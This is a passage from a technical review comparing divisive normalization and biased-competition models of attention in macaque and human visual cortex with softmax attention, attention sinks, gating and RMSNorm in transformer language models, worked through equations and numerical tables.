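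On each trial, a cue directed attention to one side of the screen or to neither. Two patches then appeared briefly, one on each side, and a second cue showed which one to judge. When the first cue had pointed to a side, it could be the correct one or the wrong one. In one condition the patches were small and each could appear at any of five positions, which encouraged people to spread their attention. In the other, the patches were large and always appeared in the same place. One experiment used sudden cues that attract attention automatically, and another used cues that people followed voluntarily. Each experiment had four participants, most of whom completed between about 9,000 and 15,000 trials.

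With small patches, people reached half of their best performance at 22.5% contrast when the automatic cue was correct and at 32.1% when it was wrong, but the cue had no reliable effect on their best performance. With large patches, a correct cue improved performance at high contrast but did not reliably change the contrast people needed to reach half of their best performance.

For automatic attention, the results ruled out both a model with only contrast gain and a model with only response gain. For voluntary attention, they ruled out the contrast-gain model but not the response-gain model. Brain imaging confirmed that attention-related activity in V1 spread more widely when people did not know where the patches would appear.

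This is good evidence, because the prediction came from the model in advance and few rival models share it. But Herrmann and colleagues changed the size of the patches and the spread of attention together, so they could not measure their separate effects. They also infer firing rates from performance. That inference is simplest if the noise in neurons stays the same as firing rates rise, but in recordings the noise usually grows with the rate.

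### Fitting the responses of single neurons

Lee and Maunsell fitted their own normalization model to 25 MT neurons in one monkey. Each receptive field contained two patches of drifting stripes, one moving in the neuron's preferred direction and one in the opposite direction. In the task that measured the effect of attention, the patches had equal contrast and the monkey attended to one or the other. In the task that measured normalization, the monkey attended to a distant location while one patch had twice the contrast of the other.

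In Lee and Maunsell's model, the response is a weighted average of the inputs from the two stimuli. A stimulus's weight depends on its contrast, and attention changes only this weight. With four adjustable parameters and 30 data points per neuron, the model explained a median of 95% of the variance in the average responses. Several variants would probably have fitted about as well, and Lee and Maunsell say they could not determine from their data exactly how attention changes the weight. The model also wrongly predicts that attention has no effect on spontaneous firing.

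The correlation between normalization and attention, mentioned in the previous section, is stronger evidence for the model than the fit is. If attention works only by altering normalization, a neuron without normalization should show no effect of attention. The line through the 25 neurons passed almost exactly through zero. Neurons that respond equally to both directions would show neither effect, which could create the correlation artificially, but Lee and Maunsell found that direction preference did not explain the correlation. On average, their neurons responded 15 times as strongly to the preferred direction as to the opposite one.

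The standard normalization equation assumes that all stimuli of equal contrast add equally to the divisor. Ni, Ray and Maunsell (2012), in *Tuned Normalization Explains the Size of Attention Modulations*, instead let a stimulus that the neuron does not prefer add less to its divisor than a preferred one, by an amount that may differ between neurons. They found that this variation explained well why attention strongly affects some MT neurons and hardly affects others. It also explained why attending to the preferred stimulus tends to change the response more than attending to the non-preferred one.

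Verhoef and Maunsell (2016), in *Attention operates uniformly throughout the classical receptive field and the surround*, applied a similar idea to V4, using the equation

R = (L₁ + L₂) / (α₁ + α₂ + σ)

L₁ and L₂ are the drives from two stimuli, and α₁ and α₂ are the amounts of suppression each stimulus contributes. Attention multiplies the L and the α of the attended stimulus by a gain. The next table uses invented values to compare two neurons that differ only in α₂. For both, L₁ = 1, L₂ = 0.1, α₁ = 1, σ = 0.2 and the gain is 2.

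| Stimuli and attention | α₂ = 1 | α₂ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred alone, unattended | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Both, attention elsewhere | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Both, attention on preferred | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| Both, attention on non-preferred | 0.38 | 0.75 |

The non-preferred stimulus gives both neurons the same weak drive, and attention's gain is the same for both. But this stimulus barely suppresses the second neuron, so attention can remove or add little suppression. The asymmetry that Ni and colleagues reported also appears. In the second neuron, attention to the preferred stimulus raises the response by 11%, while attention to the non-preferred stimulus lowers it by only 5%.

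Verhoef and Maunsell recorded from 728 V4 neurons in two monkeys as the animals watched one of four locations for a faint white spot. Sometimes two nearby stimuli both lay inside a neuron's receptive field. At other times one lay in the surround, where a stimulus does not excite the neuron but can suppress it.

Attention had large effects only when the neuron responded very differently to the two stimuli and the weaker stimulus suppressed the response to the stronger one. Two example neurons show this. Both responded strongly to a stimulus in the receptive field and very little to one in the surround. In the first neuron, the surround stimulus caused strong suppression, and moving attention between the two stimuli changed the response more than threefold. In the second, it caused hardly any suppression, and moving attention changed the response by less than a fifth.

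The same rule held whether the second stimulus lay inside the receptive field or in the surround. The model explained a median of 87% of the variance in data not used to fit it. Giving every neuron the same attentional gain reduced this only to 86%, while giving them all the same suppression reduced it to 77%. The attention signal to V4 may therefore be fairly uniform and affect neurons differently because they differ in suppression.

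These fits also support an assumption of the 2009 model. Verhoef and Maunsell let suppression take any value at each location, and found that excitation and suppression were both strongest at the centre of the receptive field, with suppression extending further out. Reynolds and Heeger had assumed this arrangement based on V1 data. But Verhoef and Maunsell found no sign that suppression in V4 depended on the orientation of the stimulus, whereas Ni and colleagues found that suppression in MT was tuned to the direction of motion.

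Brain imaging in people provides similar evidence. *Normalization governs attentional modulation within human visual cortex* (2019) reports that stripes produced a weaker response when their surroundings had the same orientation than when the surroundings were at right angles. The size of this difference, used as a measure of tuned normalization in each small patch of cortex, was related to how strongly attention affected the same patch in a separate measurement.

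### Where the model fits less well

The results from V1 are much less favourable. In *Attention and normalization circuits in macaque V1*, Sanayei, Herrero and colleagues (2015) recorded from 105 neurons in two monkeys. A dark bar appeared in the receptive field, either alone or surrounded by 20 other bars, while the monkey attended to it or to a matching bar on the other side of the screen. The surrounding bars usually reduced the response, and the study used this reduction to measure normalization.

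If attention acts through normalization, it should most affect the neurons that the surround suppresses most. Sanayei and colleagues compared the two effects in four ways. Two comparisons gave moderate positive correlations, 0.43 and 0.31, and one gave no correlation. The fourth, which they considered critical, compared the effect of attending to a bar shown alone with the suppression measured while attention was elsewhere. Its correlation was −0.17 when they used responses to each neuron's preferred orientation and +0.18 when they averaged over all orientations. Neither was statistically significant.

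They then compared models in which attention affected the divisor with models in which it did not. The models that left attention out of the divisor best described 69 of the 105 neurons (66%). For 59 of these neurons, the best model added a constant to the drive when the monkey attended. This additive model explained 96% of the variance across the whole population.

Verhoef and Maunsell object that Sanayei and colleagues never had the monkeys attend to the surrounding bars. The V1 experiment therefore could not test the 2009 model's prediction that attending to a suppressive stimulus lowers the response. It also used only one contrast, so it could not separate contrast gain from response gain, where the competing models differ most. These limitations are real, but they don't make the results evidence for the model, and attention may still work differently in V1.

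Other results from V4 are less favourable to the model. According to Sanayei and colleagues, Ghose and Maunsell (2008) concluded that attention in V4 most likely changes the strength of a neuron's inputs, and that it acts through normalization in fewer than 40% of neurons. This is hard to reconcile with the close fits that Verhoef and Maunsell obtained in the same area eight years later. Part of the disagreement may be about terminology, because in the 2009 model attention also multiplies the inputs, and normalization then determines the effect.

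Ghose and Maunsell also tested whether competition in V4 is winner-take-all. Their model had a parameter that allowed this, but Reynolds and Heeger report that winner-take-all behaviour did not fit the data well. This agrees with the earlier recordings in V2 and V4, in which the unattended bar kept a quarter to a third of the weight. In the general equation, a large exponent n would make competition winner-take-all. If two drives are 2 and 1 and σ is negligible, the stronger one gets 67% of the total response when n is 1, 80% when n is 2 and 99.9% when n is 10.

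Another difficulty is the suppressive field, which is so broad in the 2009 model that a stimulus suppresses neurons of nearly all preferences. *Attention to visual motion suppresses neuronal and behavioral sensitivity in nearby feature space* (2022) reports that attending to one direction of motion reduced sensitivity in MT and the neighbouring area MST to directions close to it. A normalization model might reproduce this if its pool were tuned to direction and if attention's feedback, or the inhibition it triggers, were more broadly tuned than the excitation.

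The model also describes only steady responses. Reynolds and Heeger point out that, in the V4 experiment from 2000, attention had no effect on the initial burst of firing that followed a high-contrast stimulus. A version of the model in which the division works through feedback might explain why the effect of attention is delayed. The model doesn't cover how attention makes firing less variable from one presentation to the next, or how it changes how closely neurons synchronise their firing.

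### What makes some neurons normalize more than others?

The equation describes what neurons compute but not how they do it. One early proposal was shunting inhibition, in which inhibitory inputs make a neuron's membrane leakier, so the same input current has less effect. Later work showed that shunting inhibition alone subtracts from firing rates rather than dividing them. Other proposals involve synapses that weaken with repeated use, changes in background noise, or a combination of mechanisms.

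Song, Ruff and colleagues (2026), in *Neuronal heterogeneity of normalization strength in a circuit model*, investigated why normalization strength varies between neurons, using a simulated network with no built-in division. In the network, 5,000 V1 neurons send signals to a second layer, representing V4 or MT, of 20,000 excitatory and 5,000 inhibitory neurons. The neurons in this second layer also excite and inhibit one another, mostly over short distances.

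To measure normalization, Song and colleagues showed the network two striped images, separately and then together. They added each neuron's responses to the separate images and divided the total by its response to both at once. A neuron that adds its inputs scores 1, and one that takes their plain average scores 2. Most of the simulated neurons scored between 1 and 2, and the range was similar to that of neurons recorded in monkey V4 and MT.

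The most common score, about 1.5, comes from the firing rates of the simulated V1 neurons, which fire at 5 spikes per second without an image and 10 with one. Each image alone gives the next layer an average input of 10 + 5 = 15, and the two together give it 20, so the score is (15 + 15)/20 = 1.5. The V1 input could not explain why individual neurons varied so widely around this value, since its correlation with their normalization was only 0.19.

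Inhibition from within the second layer predicted normalization much better. Song and colleagues calculated the same score for the inhibitory current that each neuron received, and found a correlation of −0.70 with the score for its firing rate. The correlation is negative because neurons with strong normalization received disproportionately more inhibition from their neighbours when both images appeared, which gives a low inhibition score. When the connections within the layer were weak, normalization varied much less between neurons.

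Variation in normalization between neurons may be useful. When Song and colleagues gave every neuron the same number of input connections, normalization became more uniform, and a sample of the same number of neurons carried less information about an image's contrast. The advantage of varied normalization shrank as the sample grew. Neurons with strong normalization also carried more information per spike, as long as the total number of spikes was small.

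The network also reproduced a finding that Song and colleagues had not built into it. In recordings, the responses of neurons with similar normalization tend to vary together from one presentation to the next, even after accounting for similarities in the stimuli they prefer. Their version of a well-known alternative, the stabilized supralinear network, did not reproduce this finding. Its normalization depended strongly on each neuron's preferred orientation, which the recordings do not show.

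Recurrent inhibition is only one possible explanation. Recent experiments suggest that the input to V1 is enough to explain normalization there, without inhibition from within the area. Differences between neurons in their dendrites, ion channels or speed of adaptation could also produce a range of normalization strengths. If attention mainly targets inhibitory neurons, as some experiments and models suggest, inhibition could explain why normalization and attention vary together. Song and colleagues' network does not simulate attention, which they leave to a future version.

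## Is softmax the same formula as divisive normalization?

Softmax is a special case of divisive normalization, but only after a change of variables, and it leaves out the semi-saturation constant σ. The general normalization equation is

Rⱼ = γ · Dⱼⁿ / (σⁿ + Σₖ Dₖⁿ)

Set γ to 1 and σ to 0, and write each drive as Dⱼ = exp(sⱼ/n). Raising this to the power n gives exp(sⱼ), so the equation becomes

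Rⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

which is the softmax of the scores sⱼ. The substitution also works in reverse. Any positive drive Dⱼ corresponds to the score sⱼ = n · ln Dⱼ, where ln is the natural logarithm.

If two inputs have drives of 3 and 1 and n is 2, normalization squares the drives and divides each square by their sum, 10, which gives outputs of 0.9 and 0.1. The matching scores are 2 ln 3 ≈ 2.20 and 2 ln 1 = 0. Their exponentials are 9 and 1, so softmax gives the same outputs. The table shows this pair under several changes, both without σ, as in softmax, and with σ = 1.

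| Change | Drives | Scores | Outputs, σ = 0 | Outputs, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 1 | 2.20, 0 | 0.900, 0.100 | 0.818, 0.091 |
| Both drives doubled | 6, 2 | 3.58, 1.39 | 0.900, 0.100 | 0.878, 0.098 |
| Both scores doubled | 9, 1 | 4.39, 0 | 0.988, 0.012 | 0.976, 0.012 |
| Weaker drive doubled | 3, 2 | 2.20, 1.39 | 0.692, 0.308 | 0.643, 0.286 |
| Both drives cut to a tenth | 0.3, 0.1 | −2.41, −4.61 | 0.900, 0.100 | 0.082, 0.009 |

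Doubling both drives adds 1.39 to both scores, and adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the softmax output. Doubling both scores has the same effect as squaring the drives or raising n from 2 to 4, and it gives the stronger input nearly all the weight.

Machine-learning researchers usually describe this kind of sharpening with a temperature T, which divides the scores before softmax exponentiates them. If the scores are the logarithms of the drives, T is 1/n, so an exponent of 2 is a temperature of 0.5. Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism*, treat the usual √dₖ as a temperature applied to the dot products. They also show that the maximum sensitivity of the weights to small changes in the scores is proportional to 1/T, up to a fixed ceiling, so a sharper softmax is harder to train stably.

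In a transformer, n and the drives have no separate meaning. A score of 2.20 could come from a drive of 3 with an exponent of 2, or from a drive of 9 with an exponent of 1. In V1, experimenters can estimate n because they control the stimulus contrast.

### Gains and values

Multiplying a drive by a gain g adds n · ln g to its score. In the fourth row of the table, a gain of 2 on the weaker input adds 1.39 to its score, roughly triples its output, and reduces the stronger input's output by about a quarter. The attention field in Reynolds and Heeger's model has this effect because it multiplies drives before the division.

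Some recent transformer designs add such a term explicitly. In *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* (2026), each head computes an extra score for every token from that token's own vector and adds it to the token's ordinary score. This multiplies the token's contribution, before the division, by the exponential of the extra score, which is the same for every query in that head. *Heads of Security* (2026), which aims to make language models more resistant to malicious instructions hidden in their input, adds the logarithm of a learned gate between 0 and 1. A gate of 0.5 lowers a token's score by 0.69, which halves its exponential.

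The match also covers the values that attention averages. In the previous section, a neuron's response to two stimuli was

R = γ(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂) / (c₁ + c₂ + σ)

where c is the contrast of each stimulus and w is how well it drives this neuron. One entry of an attention head's output has the same form. The exponential of a token's score takes the place of c, and the matching entry of its value vector takes the place of w. If the values in our example are 1 and 0.2, the output is (9 × 1 + 1 × 0.2)/10, or 0.92. With σ at 1 it would be 0.84. So an entry of the head's output, rather than a single attention weight, is the better counterpart of a neuron that sees two stimuli at once. Unlike firing rates, though, entries of the output can be negative.

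### Which number is the drive?

The score sⱼ is a more natural candidate for the drive than exp(sⱼ/n), even though exp(sⱼ/n) works algebraically. A neuron's drive is roughly a weighted sum of its inputs, and a score is also a weighted sum because it is a scaled dot product.

In *Softplus Attention with Re-weighting Boosts Length Extrapolation in Large Language Models*, Gao, Spratling and Gionfrida (2025) write Heeger's model as f(Eᵢ)/(σ + Σⱼ f(Eⱼ)), where E is the excitatory input and f is some nonlinear function, and observe that softmax follows when f is the exponential. That is correct if f can be any function, but in Heeger's equation f is a power, and exponents measured in V1 mostly lie between 1 and 3.5.

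The power law depends on the ratio between inputs and the exponential on their difference, so they respond differently when the inputs change. Suppose the inputs 3 and 1 are used directly as the softmax scores. Softmax gives 0.881 and 0.119, close to the 0.9 and 0.1 from normalization. If both inputs double, softmax gives 0.982 and 0.018, while normalization still gives 0.9 and 0.1. If both original inputs increase by 3, to 6 and 4, softmax still gives 0.881 for the stronger input, but normalization drops to 0.692.

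Divisive normalization mostly preserves the ratios between drives, which is useful for vision. Raising the contrast of a whole image multiplies all the drives by about the same factor, so the relative responses stay almost unchanged. With softmax, however, doubling the length of a query vector doubles every score and sharpens the weights. Mudarisov and colleagues prove that the weights must stay close to uniform unless the query and key vectors are long enough relative to the temperature.

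Designers can remove this dependence by fixing the lengths of the vectors. The *DeepSeek-V4* technical report (2026) describes rescaling the queries and the shared key-value vectors to a standard size just before attention, to keep the scores from growing too large. This separate normalization step makes the scores insensitive to the vectors' original lengths, which softmax alone does not do.

The two functions also differ at low inputs. The exponential accepts negative scores and never reaches zero, whereas a power law requires non-negative drives and gives exactly zero when the drive is zero. A zero drive corresponds to a score of minus infinity, which transformers assign to tokens that a position must not attend to.

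Gao and colleagues tested how much the exponential matters by training versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on 10.2 billion tokens. In one version, they replaced the exponential with softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), which also stays positive but grows much more slowly. They kept the division by the sum, standardised the lengths of queries and keys, and scaled the scores according to the number of tokens in view. At the training length of 1,024 tokens, this version did slightly better than ordinary softmax, and the other alternatives they tested were also close. They concluded from separate tests, which altered the sign and normalization of the weights, that the division plays the central role.

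Division was not sufficient, however, because performance fell when they used a function that sets negative scores to zero. Their explanation is that a token with a weight of exactly zero gets no learning signal, so training cannot raise its weight again. When every weight is positive, the shared divisor makes each weight depend on every score. In our example, a small increase in the first score raises the first weight by 0.09 times that increase and lowers the second by the same amount. Gao and colleagues compare this to lateral inhibition, in which active neurons suppress their neighbours.

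Even exact division may be unnecessary. *LENS* (Liu, Ullah and Kumar, 2026) first rewrites softmax as exp(sᵢ − μ), where μ is the logarithm of the summed exponentials, so dividing drives is the same as subtracting a shared quantity from scores. It then replaces the formula with two tiny neural networks. One computes a single number from all the scores for a query, and the other computes each weight from that number and the corresponding score. On a small image-classification test, a transformer with this replacement reached 78.8% accuracy, compared with 80.3% for the original. With its other normalization steps also replaced, it reached 80.0%. The weights no longer summed to one, but each still depended on a signal pooled from all the inputs.

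### The size of the pool

In cortex, the normalization pool is local, and stimuli can add different amounts to a neuron's divisor. In ordinary softmax attention, the pool is every token the query can attend to. Distance affects the sum only through the scores, and each token's term in the divisor equals its numerator.

Because softmax adds up its pool instead of averaging it, weights shrink as the text grows. If one input has a drive of 3 and 99 others have a drive of 1, the strongest input's weight is 9/108, or 0.083, down from 0.9 with one competitor. Its drive would have to rise to about 30 to restore a weight of 0.9. Mudarisov and colleagues prove that when scores stay within fixed limits, every weight is of the order of 1/L, where L is the number of tokens. The proof covers any smooth positive function of the scores that does not depend on L, so weights under a power law would shrink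 too.

Some attention designs multiply the scores by the logarithm of the number of tokens the softmax covers. In the normalization equation, this is equivalent to increasing the exponent as the normalization pool grows.

Other designs restrict the pool to nearby tokens in some layers. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, released with public weights in August 2025, alternate between layers that attend to the whole text and layers that attend to a window of 128 tokens. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, from January 2026, uses 128-token windows in 39 of its 48 layers. Every token inside a window still counts equally before its score is taken into account.

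### What happens without σ

In the last row of the table, both drives are weak. Divisive normalization with σ at 1 gives two outputs near zero, but softmax still gives 0.9 and 0.1 because it depends only on the relative strength of the drives. An attention head therefore passes on a full-sized average of the values even if no token is relevant to its query.

Richter and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage*, criticised this constraint early on. When weights are positive and sum to one, the output must lie within the region enclosed by the value vectors. They tried subtracting the mean from the scores and dividing by their spread, which allows negative weights. In more than 25,000 training runs on artificial tasks, models with softmax worked over a narrower range of training settings. Yet every design they compared solved their first task under some setting,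 so the constraint seems to make training more sensitive to its settings but doesn't necessarily prevent learning.

In trained transformers, attention heads often put most of their weight on an attention sink, a token whose content hardly matters and which is usually the first in the text. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a widely discussed explanation is that softmax must distribute all its weight even when no key is relevant.

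*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) supports this explanation with a proof and a controlled test. In the test, a model must give a special response only at a trigger token. After training, a one-layer softmax model put nearly all its weight on the first token at every non-trigger position. A model that set negative scores to zero and did not normalize the rest solved the task about equally well, with almost no weight on the first token. The task is artificial, but changing only the attention function removed the sink, which is good evidence that normalization caused the sink in this task.

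In the 2009 model, a wide attention field produces contrast gain by making σ matter less. With σ at 1, doubling both weak drives in our example raises the stronger output from 0.082 to 0.257. Softmax has no σ, so the same gain cancels out. Softmax can shift weight between tokens, but it cannot reproduce this form of contrast gain.

### Models that put σ back

The constant σⁿ behaves like one more competitor, with a fixed score of b = n · ln σ and nothing to contribute to the output. Adding such a competitor to softmax gives

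wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σₖ exp(sₖ))

In 2023, Miller proposed a version with b = 0, which adds 1 to the divisor, as in the σ = 1 column of the table. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) studies a more general form that also multiplies the numerator by a constant v. This is the complete normalization equation, with v as γ and exp(b) as σⁿ.

Several recent models include the extra term. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that each attention head has a learned bias in the softmax divisor, which lets the head attend to no tokens. The model discards the weight computed for this extra score, so the remaining weights sum to less than one. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes the same design, and DeepSeek-V4 also learns one extra score per head. None of the three reports presents the term as a model of neurons.

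Xiaomi tested the term on a smaller model of 32 billion parameters. The numbers are scores on standard tests, where higher is better.

| Test | All layers see the whole text | 128-token windows, no extra term | 128-token windows, extra term |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 57.3 | 54.9 | 58.3 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 54.7 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 53.2 | 52.8 | 53.7 |
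| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 34.2 | 36.9 | 36.9 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 9.5 | 8.9 | 10.3 |

The term improved four of the five results and left the fifth unchanged. A likely reason is that a short window soon no longer includes the first token, so heads in those layers can't use it as a sink. This is consistent with an earlier finding, described in *Affine-Scaled Attention* (Bae, Park and colleagues, 2026), that models restricted to a sliding window recovered much of their lost performance when they could still attend to the first few tokens.

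The extra score does not always help. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports a test of the gpt-oss design. The extra score took most of the sink-like weight in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others. Prediction accuracy did not clearly improve, so the developers left the extra score out. The lack of σ is probably not the only reason sinks form.

Restoring σ also means that a uniform gain affects the output again. Giving every token the same gate has no effect in an ordinary transformer, but in gpt-oss it shifts weight between the tokens and the extra score. When *Heads of Security* added its gates to gpt-oss, it therefore gated the extra score too, so that the untrained gates would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

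### Gains applied after softmax

Other models leave softmax unchanged and multiply its result by a learned gate between 0 and 1. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model with one gate per head, computed from the vector of the position being updated. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with a separate gate for every entry of a head's output. *TSGate* (2026), which applies the idea to image generation, notes that the coefficients on the value vectors then sum to the gate instead of to 1. The gate doesn't change the coefficients' relative sizes.

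This resembles σ, and the two are closely related. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that softmax with an extra score b is exactly ordinary softmax multiplied by the gate

Z / (Z + exp(b)), where Z = Σₖ exp(sₖ)

In our example with σ = 1, Z is 10 for the strong drives, so the gate is 0.909, and 0.909 × 0.9 gives the 0.818 in the table. For the weak drives, Z is 0.1 and the gate is 0.091. With σ, the gate depends on the total drive and approaches zero when nothing matches the query.

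The gate in Step 3.5 Flash depends on the position's own vector instead. Its designers rewrite it as a sink whose strength varies with the input. The algebra is valid, but the sink's term in the divisor is proportional to Z. If the gate is 0.5, the term is 10 for the strong drives and 0.1 for the weak ones, and the outputs are 0.45 and 0.05 in both cases. The gate is therefore closer to γ than to σ. A model could still learn to close the gate at positions where attention is unlikely to find anything relevant.

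Yang and Wang similarly distinguish attention, in which normalization makes inputs compete, from gating, which can open or close every channel at once.

Bae and colleagues prefer an input-dependent multiplier because the extra learned score in gpt-oss is the same for every input. In their trained models, the extra score let the total weight fall below one, but only over a limited range. The formula doesn't impose this limit, because the equivalent gate can take any value between 0 and 1 as Z changes. The range must have been narrow because Z varied little in those models relative to the learned score.

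A gate after softmax can change what the model learns, even though it acts on weights that softmax has already computed. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) compares matched language models of 2.8 billion parameters trained with and without such gates. The gates cut the weight on the first token about 13-fold. A plausible reason is that a gated head can shrink its output directly, so it relies less on a sink.

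### RMSNorm and LayerNorm

Transformers also normalize the vectors that pass between their components. Layer normalization, or LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation. Root mean square normalization, or RMSNorm, skips the subtraction. For a vector x with d entries, Liu and colleagues give the formulas as

LayerNorm: yᵢ = γᵢ (xᵢ − mean(x)) / √(var(x) + ε) + βᵢ

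RMSNorm: yᵢ = γᵢ xᵢ / √(mean(x²) + ε)

The network learns γᵢ and βᵢ, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The gpt-oss models apply RMSNorm to vectors of 2,880 entries before every attention block and every block that processes each position separately.

RMSNorm is closer to Heeger's equation than it looks. With γᵢ at 1, squaring its output gives

yᵢ² = d · xᵢ² / (d·ε + Σₖ xₖ²)

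This is the normalization equation with an exponent of 2, σ² equal to d·ε and a scale of d. For entries of 3 and 1, RMSNorm gives 1.342 and 0.447. Their squares are 1.8 and 0.2, and dividing these by d = 2 gives back 0.9 and 0.1. The next table compares how the operations respond to changes in this pair, with σ and ε set to 0, γ to 1 and β to 0.

| Operation | 3, 1 | Doubled: 6, 2 | 1 added: 4, 2 |
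|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization, n = 2 | 0.900, 0.100 | 0.900, 0.100 | 0.800, 0.200 |
| Softmax, inputs as scores | 0.881, 0.119 | 0.982, 0.018 | 0.881, 0.119 |
| RMSNorm | 1.342, 0.447 | 1.342, 0.447 | 1.265, 0.632 |
| LayerNorm | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |

Like divisive normalization, RMSNorm gives the same output when all its inputs are scaled by the same factor, but a different output when a constant is added to them. LayerNorm's output doesn't change in either case. Many machine-learning normalization methods compute a standard deviation, which Yang and Wang doubt that neurons do. But models of the neurons that carry signals from the retina to the cortex divide by a similar measure of how much contrast varies nearby, and neural circuits might approximate such a measure without calculating it explicitly.

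RMSNorm also differs from cortical normalization in other ways. It preserves a 3 to 1 ratio between entries, while an exponent of 2 in Heeger's equation would make it 9 to 1. Designers usually make ε so small that even weak vectors come out at full size, whereas σ keeps responses to weak inputs small. RMSNorm pools over all the features of a single position, while the pool in V1 covers both nearby locations and different orientations. Softmax pools over positions for a single query.

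RMSNorm is the best match for Heeger's original account of V1. It acts directly on a layer's activity, its output doesn't depend on the overall scale of that activity, and the comparison doesn't require logarithms. The best match for the 2009 model of attention is softmax with a learned extra score, as in gpt-oss and DeepSeek-V4. In both the 2009 model and this form of softmax, a signal separate from the inputs can favour some of them before the division, and all the outputs can be weak at once. RMSNorm has no counterpart to the attention field, because its learned gains γᵢ act after the division and stay the same for every input.

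## Does self-attention select in the way biased competition describes?

Self-attention selects as biased competition describes in one respect. An attention head combines tokens with the same kind of weighted average that Reynolds and colleagues used in 1999 to combine stimuli, and a bias shifts both averages in the same way. The two differ in what happens to the losing inputs, where the bias comes from and how long the competition lasts. There are differences in behaviour too. The vision transformer described below that behaves most like an attending monkey has a memory that ordinary transformers lack.

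### The 1999 model as an attention head

The 1999 model gives a neuron's steady response as y = B·E/(E + I + A). Let xᵢ be the activity of the input neurons that respond to stimulus i, and let w⁺ᵢ and w⁻ᵢ be the strengths of their excitatory and inhibitory connections to the neuron. Then E is the sum of all the xᵢw⁺ᵢ, and I is the sum of all the xᵢw⁻ᵢ. If A is 0, the response is

y = B · Σᵢ xᵢw⁺ᵢ / Σᵢ xᵢ(w⁺ᵢ + w⁻ᵢ)

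Now define two quantities for each stimulus:

aᵢ = xᵢ(w⁺ᵢ + w⁻ᵢ)

vᵢ = B · w⁺ᵢ / (w⁺ᵢ + w⁻ᵢ)

Multiplying them gives B·xᵢw⁺ᵢ, so the response becomes

y = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ / Σᵢ aᵢ

One entry of an attention head's output has this form, where aᵢ is the exponential of a token's score and vᵢ is an entry of its value vector. The rewriting follows from the published model by algebra, with the one added assumption that A is 0.

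Here aᵢ is the total input from stimulus i, and vᵢ is the response to that stimulus alone. Attention multiplies both connection strengths by 5, which raises aᵢ fivefold but leaves vᵢ unchanged because the 5 cancels. Attention therefore changes the weights but not the values. In a softmax, the same bias would add ln 5, or about 1.61, to the attended token's score.

In the earlier example, the preferred and poor stimuli both have an aᵢ of 1, and their values are 0.8 and 0.2. The response to the pair is 0.50. It rises to 0.70 with attention on the preferred stimulus and falls to 0.30 with attention on the poor one. These responses are close to those in the earlier table, where A was 0.2.

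Restoring A adds a competitor with a fixed weight and a value of zero, like the extra learned score in gpt-oss. This matters most when there is only one stimulus. Without A, a lone stimulus has a weight of 1 whether or not the animal attends to it, so attention has no effect. With A at 0.2, attention raises the response to the preferred stimulus from 0.67 to 0.77.

The rewriting also separates how much a stimulus influences the response to a pair from the response it evokes alone, as it must to fit the recordings. Transformers make the same separation by using different learned matrices to produce keys and values. In the brain model, this influence and the response to the stimulus alone depend on the same two connection strengths, but two strengths are enough to set them independently.

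Contrast affects xᵢ, so it changes the weights but not the values. The 1999 model therefore predicted that raising the contrast of a poor stimulus would make it suppress the response to a preferred one more strongly, even if the poor stimulus excited the neuron on its own. According to Reynolds and Heeger, Reynolds and Desimone found in 2003 that suppression increased with the contrast of the poor stimulus.

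We can also use the rewriting to estimate how strong the bias was in the recordings. Let p be the weight of the attended stimulus. If attention multiplies aᵢ by a gain g, it also multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by g. The table applies this to the published averages for pairs that attention significantly affected, and to the 1999 simulation.

| Source and attended bar | Weight with attention elsewhere | Weight when attended | Implied gain |
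|---|---|---|---|
| V2, second bar | 0.47 | 0.69 | 2.5 |
| V2, first bar | 0.45 | 0.76 | 3.9 |
| V4, second bar | 0.49 | 0.83 | 5.1 |
| V4, first bar | 0.40 | 0.79 | 5.6 |
| Simulation, second bar | 0.52 | 0.78 | 3.3 |
| Simulation, first bar | 0.48 | 0.82 | 4.9 |

These estimates are rough. The true gain in the simulation was 5, but the calculation gives 3.3 and 4.9, probably because each published weight comes from a line fitted across many different neurons. The recorded rows also leave out the pairs that attention did not significantly change, which make up more than half of the total. Across all pairs, the implied gain is about 2. A transformer could produce a bias in the range of these estimates by adding about 0.7 to 1.7 to a score.

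A single head is less flexible than a population of neurons because it applies the same weights to every entry of its output. In the first experiment of the 1999 paper, the second bar had a weight of 0.82 for one V4 neuron and 0.11 for another. Some of that difference may be due to the bars, which also varied from neuron to neuron. But if neurons weight the same two stimuli differently, as the model allows, it would take several heads to reproduce their responses.

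### What happens to the loser

Desimone (1998) describes attention in terms of competition among all the stimuli in the visual field for control over behaviour. In an attention head, tokens compete only for a share of the average that updates one position.

In the 2009 model, normalization divides the neuron's own firing rate. When a stimulus loses the competition, the neurons that represent it fire less, and every area that receives input from them gets a weaker signal. Softmax instead normalizes weights, which a transformer keeps separate from the content they apply to. A token with a weight of 0.01 at one position keeps its vector and value at full strength. Another position, or another head at the same position, can give it a weight of 0.9 at the same time, and the residual stream carries its vector to the next layer.

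The 1999 model is closer to a transformer here. Its attention strengthens the connections from the attended stimulus's input neurons without changing any input neuron's activity. A losing stimulus is still fully represented one stage earlier, and only its effect on the recorded neuron shrinks. An attention head works the same way, which helps explain why the algebra matches so closely. Reynolds and colleagues chose this mechanism for convenience, though, and said that the real one was unknown.

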